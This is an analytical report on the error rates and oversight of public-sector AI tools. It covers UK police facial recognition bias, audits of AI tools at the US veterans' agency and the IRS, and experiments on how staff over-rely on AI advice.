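The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. Days later, Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported, citing police documents, that police chiefs had received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, had the threshold raised to a level at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

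The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, later reviewed the same episode and dated it slightly differently. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers the inspectors' November 2026 report, the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. Both accounts can be right if the NPCC decided on the change in October and announced it in November, and in both the higher threshold lasted weeks.

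According to the documents, the official reason was that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

The police counted this as a loss of leads, but a possible match is only a lead if it is the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 of every 99 true matches. If police images were as good as the laboratory's, and the police set the threshold no higher than 0.90, the person sought could have been in the database in at most about 15% of searches. The lower setting returned possible matches in 56% of searches, so at least about 41% of all searches would have returned only wrong people.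 That is nearly three-quarters of the searches that returned a possible match.

Police images are probably much worse than that, and if so, many of the lost matches were right. In its account of the inspection, Biometric Update says that successful matches fell along with false ones. But the published figures don't show how many of each the police lost, and the decision depended on those numbers. Somebody could have followed the investigations from a few hundred searches that returned a result only at the lower setting, to see how often the suggested person was the right one.

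The data regulator, the ICO, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) the day after publication. In it, the deputy commissioner said the ICO had heard of the bias only the week before, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". Two elected commissioners who speak on technology for the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said the police seemed to have deployed the software without adequate safeguards.

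The Home Office defends the searches by pointing to the human checks on their results. A trained operator looks at every suggested match, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and officers must find other evidence before they act. The police reissued their guidance and training, and the Home Office asked HMICFRS to inspect.

The inspectors found gaps in those safeguards, including investigators who acted on a match without corroborating it. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the NPCC's count for the 43 forces in England and Wales. Two had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none. So 31 forces could not show that they had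 done this basic check on the human review meant to compensate for the software's bias.

### The replacement's perfect score

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database's software dates from 2020 and that its maker has updated it several times since. The Home Office chose another company's algorithm, Idemia's MBSS, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of MBSS on the same photographs. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, MBSS found the right person in all 3,513 searches for people in the collection and returned nobody in searches for people who weren't in it.

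This is a much better result than Cognitec's, and it means that with good photographs the police would no longer have to choose between false matches and missed ones. It doesn't show that the algorithm is unbiased. By the rule of three, no false matches among 401 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, and for the 60 Black women the limit is about 5%. The testers also found the ideal range of thresholds using the same photographs that produced the perfect score, so new photographs might give a narrower range or none.

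Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a low threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate overall, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a high threshold that found 95% of people, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Poor CCTV images would lower the scores of true matches, so the police might want a threshold below the ideal range, as they did in 2024.

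The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves the choice of settings open. The department will base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources and monitor how they perform, and the police may consider changing them as "a matter of operational policy". The Home Office had planned to try the algorithm in real police work in early 2026. By November it was promising to make the algorithm available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also plans a law requiring forces to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate, and a regulator that could pause deployments.

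### Ten false alerts from three million faces

The Met's live cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. They raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. The Met puts its false alert rate at 0.0003%.

That rate is the ten false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of all alerts, they are 0.5%. In a British Transport Police pilot at London railway stations, cameras scanned more than 330,000 people and raised one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology. The pilot's false alert rate was the same per face scanned, but 100% as a share of alerts.

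| | Met | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3,000,000 | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0003% (1 in 300,000) | 0.0003% (1 in 330,000) |
| False alerts per alert | 0.5% (1 in 208) | 100% |

A passer-by's chance of being wrongly stopped is tiny. An officer who receives an alert needs a different figure, the chance that the alert is wrong, which depends on the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. In the Met's deployments, the cameras found one listed person for roughly every 1,450 faces. If only one in 300,000 had been on the list, half of the alerts would have been false with the same software and threshold.

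The choice of locations affects the rate per alert as much as the software does. The Met chooses locations and watchlists to find people it wants, which is sensible policing but also improves its figures.

After a court rejected a legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police's cameras in April 2026, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year", presumably the calendar year 2025. The annual report gives ten because it covers a slightly earlier period. The Met had not published a 2026 annual report by November.

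Other forces report similar results. Essex Police logged one false match in 383,000 scans. Sussex Police called its cameras "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces (Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*), but 61 alerts are too few to rule out that nearly 5% of its alerts are false.

How a force records doubtful alerts can also change its reported false alert rate. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts. On 12 December 2025, cameras in Manchester city centre scanned 40,766 faces and raised 15 alerts. The force logged 13 as confirmed true, two as unconfirmed true and none as false. If both unconfirmed alerts were wrong, 13% of that day's alerts were false.

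### Eight of the ten

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were on Black people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was "not statistically significant". If 20% of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, eight or more of the ten alerts would be on Black people by chance less than once in 10,000 times. At 40%, this would happen about once in 80 times. The Met's statement holds only if close to half of the people scanned were Black, or if the force compared the alerts with something other than the crowd it scanned.

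The make-up of the watchlist may explain the imbalance in false alerts. Most false matches in the laboratory's retrospective test were between people of the same ethnicity and sex, so a list with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts on Black passers-by even if the algorithm treated everyone alike. This would not make the imbalance any fairer to the people stopped. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged.

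Earlier laboratory work gives the Met some support. National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace, the algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police use. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, presents the result as showing that there are settings for live use with no statistically significant differences between groups. In a test of a few hundred people, though, only a fairly large difference would be statistically significant.

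### People the cameras miss

Deployment logs don't record wanted people who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. The system deletes a face within seconds if it scores below the threshold, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) explains. This protects passers-by but leaves no record of the misses. The Met would have recorded the same 2,067 correct alerts whether the cameras had missed 500 listed people (and so found 80% of them) or 3,100 (and found 40%). The British Transport Police's figures can't show whether nobody on its list used the stations or the cameras failed to recognise them.

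Testers can measure how often a system misses people by putting volunteers on a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. A Cambridge University study did something close to this with the Corsight system that Essex Police had used. Its results, published in March 2026 and reported in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, showed that the system was more likely to recognise men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. A National Physical Laboratory test of the system, published the same month, also found Black men the most likely to be recognised and white men the least, but that difference was not statistically significant.

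White offenders on the Essex watchlist might have been more likely than others to pass the cameras undetected. This would not have shown up in the force's record of one false match in 383,000 scans, which covered only people the system had flagged. Essex stopped using the cameras in August 2025, before either study came out.

### Arrests and wrongful stops

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Met made 962 arrests using it in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them linked to violence against women and girls (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, over 470,000 people passed cameras fixed to street furniture, and police made 173 arrests. The Met plans to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026 (SC Media, *London police to expand live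 facial recognition use*, 2026). Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Met and nationally, told The Straits Times that nobody had ever been arrested because of a false live alert.

Officers would have found some of these people anyway by knocking on doors. The Home Office points to a fall in crime in Croydon that coincided with the cameras, but this is weak evidence without a comparison to similar areas that had no cameras. For retrospective searches, the inspectors found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements", although they judged the tool valuable when used properly. A search takes seconds and reduces the need for public appeals.

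Mike Neville, a former Met detective who founded a unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, obtained figures showing that the Met identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025. Software accounted for 2,126 of them, or 20% (New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026)). He asks why the money isn't going to staff. His figures don't include how many images the police ran through the software or how long each identification took, so they aren't enough to determine which method is better value.

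Critics of the live cameras object to scanning millions of people without suspicion, which a lower error rate would not address. Big Brother Watch (2025) also complained that most people the Met's cameras flagged were not wanted by police. The Met counts an alert as correct if the software recognised somebody on the list. By its own figures, fewer than half of its correct alerts, 962 of 2,067, led to an arrest. Some of the others were for people under court restrictions, whom officers check and let go.

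A live facial recognition camera wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner who helped bring the failed court case. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The Met's tally of wrongful arrests does not include him because officers did not arrest him.

Wrongful arrests are better documented for retrospective searches. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him with footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. They held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch. Some forces also search local databases, so his match may not have come from the national one. According to NPCC documents from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. A year later, the inspectors could not establish with certainty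 whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

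## US veterans' hospitals and the tax service: AI in use without a record of errors

In 2026, government auditors examined AI tools at US veterans' hospitals and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. They reported missing assessments, missing test documents and no means of tracing errors, but gave no error rates. UK police chiefs, by contrast, had a laboratory's figures on how often their face-matching software was wrong.

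### The federal rule on high-impact AI

US agencies have worked under a common rule on AI since 3 April 2025, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI but to put safeguards around "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision.

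OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it is used for certain purposes, including patient diagnosis and treatment, decisions on benefits, fraud detection in government services and the identification of criminal suspects. An official who thinks a particular use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

For every high-impact use, the agency must:

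- test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- write an impact assessment, covering the data, the costs and the expected benefit compared with the existing process, and have someone who did not help to develop the tool review it
- monitor performance afterwards, with periodic human review where feasible
- train the people who operate the tool
- provide suitable human oversight
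- offer affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal
- take feedback from users and the public

An agency that cannot see a product's code still has to test it, for example by putting questions to it and examining the answers.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were doing all this. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific tool after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. Small, time-limited pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

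The memorandum sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of outputs to check, so an agency could test a tool on 20 easy cases and still have a record of testing. Whether the safeguards apply also depends on how the agency classifies its own tools, and this classification was decisive at the veterans' hospitals.

### Two chat tools for clinicians

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to US military veterans. It offers staff two general-purpose chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. A clinician enters clinical information and a prompt, and can copy the result into the patient's record.

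The VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), began a review in October 2025 and thought the risk to patients was serious enough to issue a warning before the review was finished. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the warning published in January, found that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

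The department had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked for indirect signs. Over 90 days, 10,997 people were active on a staff discussion site about VA GPT and 4,835 on another about AI in general, but many of them may never have used the tools on a patient's case. An app that two employees had built for sharing prompts provided better evidence. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. People who upload prompts are presumably keener than most, so the app shows what clinicians use the tools for but not how often.

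The inspectors also interviewed leaders and read policies, messages and meeting minutes. They did not score the tools' output. As evidence that errors were likely, they cited Asgari and colleagues (2025), who tested an AI system on clinical documentation and found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the 1.5% is a share of sentences and errors occur independently, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one serious hallucination. The share would be lower if errors cluster in certain notes. These rates are not for VA GPT or Copilot Chat, which may do better or worse.

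### Why the chat tools escaped the safeguards

The VA did not class either chat tool as high-impact. Its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The memorandum partly supports that view, since it tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, and a draft that a clinician rewrites is arguably not the principal basis for any decision.

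The inspectors rejected the comparison with a search engine, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text, such as a note for a patient's record. The VA's treatment of another product, Ambient AI Scribe, is a stronger argument against the comparison. The department is piloting the scribe, and it classed the tool as high-impact and applied all seven safeguards, although OMB lets agencies exempt small pilots. Most of the clinical prompts on the app asked a chat tool to do much the same job. Clinicians could therefore draft notes with a chat tool that was open to all staff but was not required to go through the pre-deployment testing that the scribe had passed.

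The inspectors listed the scribe's safeguards but gave no test results, so its error rate is not public either.

### No mention of AI in 180,000 safety reports

Veterans' hospitals record medical errors and near misses in a system called Joint Patient Safety Reporting, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

As with Ontario's AI scribes, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. The reporting system had no category for AI. A safety manager who reported a wrong dose would probably classify the report by what happened to the patient, and might never learn that a chat tool had written the dose. The department also had no label for AI-written text in patient records, so nobody could trace an error to its source. Its AI leaders had released the tools for clinical use without involving the National Center for Patient Safety,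 which runs the reporting programme.

The reporting system could contain no mention of AI even if the error rate were high. Suppose clinicians used the chat tools for 100,000 notes in a year and 5.3% of the drafts contained an error with a risk of serious harm, the rate that doctors in California found for an AI scribe. If clinicians caught 95% of those 5,300 errors, 265 would still enter patients' records. The rule of three doesn't apply to the absence of reports, because it assumes that somebody checked every case for the error.

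The VA's health service accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations and a third "in principle". It promised guidance by April 2027 on which clinical uses are allowed, with performance tests before deployment, monitoring and penalties for misuse. That date is a year after the memorandum's deadline, and if the department had classed the tools as high-impact, it would have needed a waiver to keep using them until then. The patient safety office now has a seat on an AI committee and plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. The new category, like the Home Office's email inbox for faulty asylum summaries, will help only with errors that somebody notices and attributes to the tool.

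### Five models that help to pick tax cases

The IRS has used AI since 2017 to help decide which tax returns, and which issues on them, deserve attention. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the agency, issued its *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The auditors examined five high-impact uses already in operation, all of which help select cases for staff to work on.

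According to ExecutiveGov, two of the five IRS AI use cases had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21. Only one had documents showing how staff had tested the quality of its data. IRS program managers and data scientists said their teams had checked the data for all five and found it fit for use. The auditors' explanation, quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, was that managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" these checks.

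The staff may well be right, but without a record nobody else can tell what they checked or whether the data has changed since. A record was especially important here because the models draw on the Compliance Data Warehouse, a store of tax data. Its internal web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions, and choosing whose return to examine looks like such a decision.

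The IRS accepted both the auditors' recommendations. It said it had adopted a standard data-quality procedure on 13 July and would finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. In their defence, managers said that in July the Treasury had still not given them guidance on implementing the memorandum. Under OMB's rule, any AI use without an assessment had to stop in April unless it had a waiver. Neither ExecutiveGov nor FedScoop mentions a waiver or a suspension.

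### An incomplete list and a smaller staff

Auditors need a list of an agency's AI tools before they can check a sample of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes gaps in the IRS's list. In June 2025 the list had 126 entries, up from 10 in 2022, and 77 of the 126 were for tools still in development. More than a quarter of the entries did not include how the tool would benefit the agency. Some tools were missing from the list, including several that officials said the agency had bought to help build criminal cases.

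Other systems appeared on the list late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to spot employees who might misuse their access, but did not list it until June 2025. The list had grown to 225 entries by December 2025, though late reporting may account for part of the growth.

The IRS also lost many of the people who could do the checking. The research unit that maintains the list told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time. According to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*, the technology office lost half its AI team and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the skills it lacks. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, November 2026) reported that the agency's total headcount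 was in line with historical levels but that the cuts had driven out "many experienced employees".

### Auditing documents and auditing outputs

The Treasury auditors and the VA's inspectors both examined how agencies managed AI, comparing policies, records and responsibilities with a rule. To learn how often a tool is wrong, an auditor has to check its output, and that kind of audit can give the opposite result from an audit of management. The four IRS models without test documents could be excellent at picking tax returns. Ontario's purchasing agency had scores on file for all 20 of its approved AI scribes, yet 12 of them had recorded a wrong drug.

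Document audits are still worth doing because they are cheap enough to cover many tools and can find a gap before anyone is harmed. An evaluator who later tests a tool also needs to know its purpose, which version was running and what data it used. But the result of a document audit, good or bad, is not evidence of whether a tool works.

The same watchdogs audit outputs when people do the work. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) covers two IRS telephone lines that received 3.8 million calls between February and May 2025. The auditors listened to 200 recordings and judged that 52 callers, or 26%, had not received good service, according to the Journal of Accountancy. They extrapolated this to about a million taxpayers. The confidence interval of 20% to 32% puts the figure between about 800,000 and 1.2 million, which is precise enough to act on.

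VA OIG (2026) checked how often staff who process disability claims were right to override the claims system. For two types of override, involving repeat medical examinations and double-counted symptoms, the inspectors estimated that 9,900 of 26,600, or 37%, were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification. The department had not been reviewing overrides regularly. The inspectors found that these errors had cost little so far, about $67,200 in improper payments and unnecessary examinations, or about $7 per error. A review of paperwork could not have shown the error rate or the cost.

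TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit of the IRS's chat services for people who owe tax, came closer to testing an automated tool. It covers live chat with employees and a chatbot. The auditors found 29 chatbot responses that lacked sufficient information and 44 keyword searches that the chatbot answered inadequately or did not recognise, according to MeriTalk's *TIGTA Finds IRS Chat Applications Lack Performance Controls, Reliable Data*. The IRS can use these findings to repair the chatbot, but an error rate can't be calculated without the number of responses and searches the auditors tried. The IRS also had no performance measures for the service. The chatbot asked users two survey questions at the end of each chat, but officials told the auditors that they did not collect or review the answers.

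### What a minimal check would take

The VA first needs a set of records from its chat tools that it can sample. If it keeps logs of the chats, it can draw from those. Otherwise it has to start saving the source material, the AI draft and the final text whenever a clinician uses a tool for a note or summary.

The department could then draw 300 drafts at random and have clinicians compare each with its source, using written rules on what counts as an error and how much harm it could do. At 20 minutes a draft, this would take 100 hours. A second clinician could re-mark 100 of them in another 33 hours to show how much the marks depend on the reviewer. If 15 drafts contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 8%. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

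The same clinicians should also mark some notes that colleagues wrote without AI, as a baseline. Comparing each draft with the final text in the patient's record would show how many errors the clinician had removed. With only 15 serious errors to follow, this estimate would be rough, but the department currently has none.

A first check on the tax models could take less work, because an audit already shows whether the tax owed changes. For each model that selects returns for audit, the IRS could take 400 closed audits at random and count those that left the tax owed unchanged. If there were 120, the share of unproductive selections would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 35%. To learn whether the model selects better than chance, the agency would also need audits of randomly selected returns, like the random requests in the UK's checks on benefit advances.

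Staff cuts make it harder for the IRS to train and judge its AI models, because fewer audits produce fewer results to use for either purpose. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model for choosing which returns to audit because there might be nobody left to carry out the audits.

### 94% of issues and 83% of claims

The VA does score random samples of its work on disability benefit claims. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that automation helps process these claims by collecting evidence and identifying what is missing, with a worker present (Stars and Stripes, 2026). She put accuracy over the previous 12 months at 93.95%, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. By June the department's published figure was "above 94 percent" (American Legion, 2026).

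That is the accuracy per issue. One claim can cover several issues, such as a knee injury, hearing loss and back pain, and the department decides each separately. Accuracy per claim is lower. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports, based on the department's public data, that about 83% of claims are free of errors, up from a low of about 79% in 2024.

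The two figures are compatible. If each issue has a chance a of being right, and errors fall independently, the chance that a claim with n issues has no error is:

share of claims without an error = aⁿ

With a at 0.94 and three issues, that is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.83.

| Issues in the claim | Claims without an error, at 94% per issue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 54% |

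The average claim could still have more than three issues, because errors cluster in some claims. If 100 claims had ten issues each, 94% accuracy would mean 60 errors among the 1,000 issues. If all 60 were in 17 claims where somebody misread the file, 83% of claims would still be free of errors.

The department can fairly quote either figure if it says which one it is using, but the rate per claim is more useful to a veteran waiting for a decision. The department completed about 3 million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year, so a 17% error rate would mean errors in about 500,000 of them, though some of those errors will not have changed a payment.

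The department's reviewers may also mark leniently. The department says it draws a statistically valid random sample, but Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits for the inspector general, told NOTUS that its reviewers use a limited checklist. Her auditors look for any departure from policy or law, and "find a higher error rate". As with the Canada Revenue Agency's call reviews, a larger sample would not correct lenient marking.

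GovCIO Media's article credits AI tools with raising accuracy to 93.95%, but that figure covers all claims processing, including work staff did without AI. The department published no comparison with claims that had less automated help. It had also hired thousands of claims processors after Congress widened eligibility in 2022, and they had gained experience by the time accuracy rose.

The department could use the sample it already draws to estimate how automation affects accuracy, by recording how much of each claim the software handled and reporting accuracy separately by level of automation. It would have to compare claims of similar difficulty, because the easiest claims are probably also the easiest to automate.

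## What makes staff over-rely on AI output, and what reduces it

The Home Office, Ontario's government and UK police leaders all defended their AI tools by pointing to the staff who check the output, but none had measured how many errors those staff catch. In tests on benefits caseworkers, radiologists, recruiters and police officers, wrong advice often made people more likely to make wrong decisions, but people also ignored much of the advice that would have helped them.

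### Trust, over-reliance and ignored advice

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when a check would have shown it to be wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions. Another is lack of time. A caseworker who approves a faulty summary because ten more are waiting may not particularly trust the tool.

| | Staff accept the output | Staff reject the output |
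|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Justified trust | Under-reliance, or ignoring good advice |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance, if a check would have revealed the error | A successful review |

Accepting AI output unchecked can be sensible. If a tool files 99% of letters correctly and a misfiled letter causes a one-day delay, rereading them all isn't worthwhile. Staff who rejected all the tool's output would catch every error but gain nothing from using it.

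*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, where someone fails to act because the tool didn't prompt them. In Amsterdam, an investigator who pursued a flagged applicant whose papers were in order would have made a commission error. An income officer who approved a suspicious application because it had no flag would have made an omission error, which is harder to discover because nobody reopens the file.

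### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool writes 10,000 summaries and 9% are flawed, as in the Home Office's asylum pilot. If caseworkers catch 80% of the 900 flawed summaries, they stop 720 and 180 pass. With N for the number of outputs, e for the tool's error rate and c for the share of flawed outputs that reviewers catch:

flawed outputs that pass = N × e × (1 − c)

| Share of flawed summaries caught | Flawed summaries that pass, out of 900 |
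|---|---|
| 95% | 45 |
| 80% | 180 |
| 50% | 450 |
| 20% | 720 |

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, because the Home Office published no rate for its caseworkers. The true number of flawed summaries that pass review could be anywhere in the table's range. Reviewers also reject some good summaries. If they rejected 5% of the 9,100 good ones, they would redo 455 unnecessarily.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when the tool improves. If the error rate fell from 9% to 3%, there would be 300 flawed summaries, and reviewers who still caught 80% would let 60 through. But if they checked less carefully and caught only 40%, 180 would get through, the same number as before, and applicants would be no better off.

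Staff may check AI output less carefully as it becomes more accurate. Someone who finds a fault in only one summary in a thousand spends weeks checking work that was fine, and so has less reason to keep looking than someone who finds one in every eleven. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argues that accurate systems earn more trust, and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. Only measurement in a given office can show how far this happens there.

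### Caseworkers and a chatbot with deliberate mistakes

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for public services. The participants were 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people with benefit programmes, including food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.

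The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%. People who had worked as quality auditors for the programme verified the answers.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of their answers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

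Even the worst chatbots helped a little on average, because the caseworkers found the questions so hard. Wrong suggestions did harm on individual questions. The researchers compared answers to 35 questions on which at least some participants had seen a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Right answers with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
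| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The easy questions give the clearest evidence of over-reliance. Three-quarters of the caseworkers could answer them unaided, but fewer than a third answered correctly when given a wrong suggestion. There were only four easy questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Most caseworkers would have got the hard questions wrong anyway, and the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, so accepting a bad suggestion on those questions was often reasonable.

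The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Their ratings of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They said they followed roughly 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate chatbots, so they were not noticeably more careful even when the chatbot was wrong half the time. This is some evidence against the idea that people become less careful as errors become rarer, but 45 questions in one sitting can't show much about a year of using the same tool.

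With the best chatbots, under-reliance caused far more errors than over-reliance. These chatbots were right at least 96% of the time, so they could mislead caseworkers on at most 4% of questions. Caseworkers using them still scored only 76%, so they lost at least 20 points by not following correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and found that it began at around 80% chatbot accuracy.

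Real caseworkers can look up a rule or ask a colleague, which should make them better at catching errors than the participants were. In the study, 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely, but the researchers kept them in the main results because divided attention is normal at work. A real chatbot that Nava, a US company, built for such caseworkers answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored 76% when the researchers made some of the questions open-ended, so its users would often see wrong answers.

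### Wrong advice in medicine

Experiments with clinicians have found similarly large effects. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

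| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Comparing ratings made with right and wrong suggestions somewhat overstates the harm, because right suggestions improve ratings, and radiologists working unaided might have scored below 80%. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 images, a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

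A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave radiology residents written cases instead of images. More advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but only 20 residents took part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below what people achieved without help.

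Results from a real clinic are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot. A classifier trained to tell their notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot did little better than guessing. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly.

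This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they caught its mistakes. If the chatbot was usually right, the notes would look much the same whether or not doctors had checked its output, and a handful of copied errors would not show up in a comparison of whole groups.

### Advice from a discriminatory system

Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to spot than an error in a single answer, because it appears only across many decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. It was presented at a conference in 2024, and the Commission summarised it for policymakers in January 2025.

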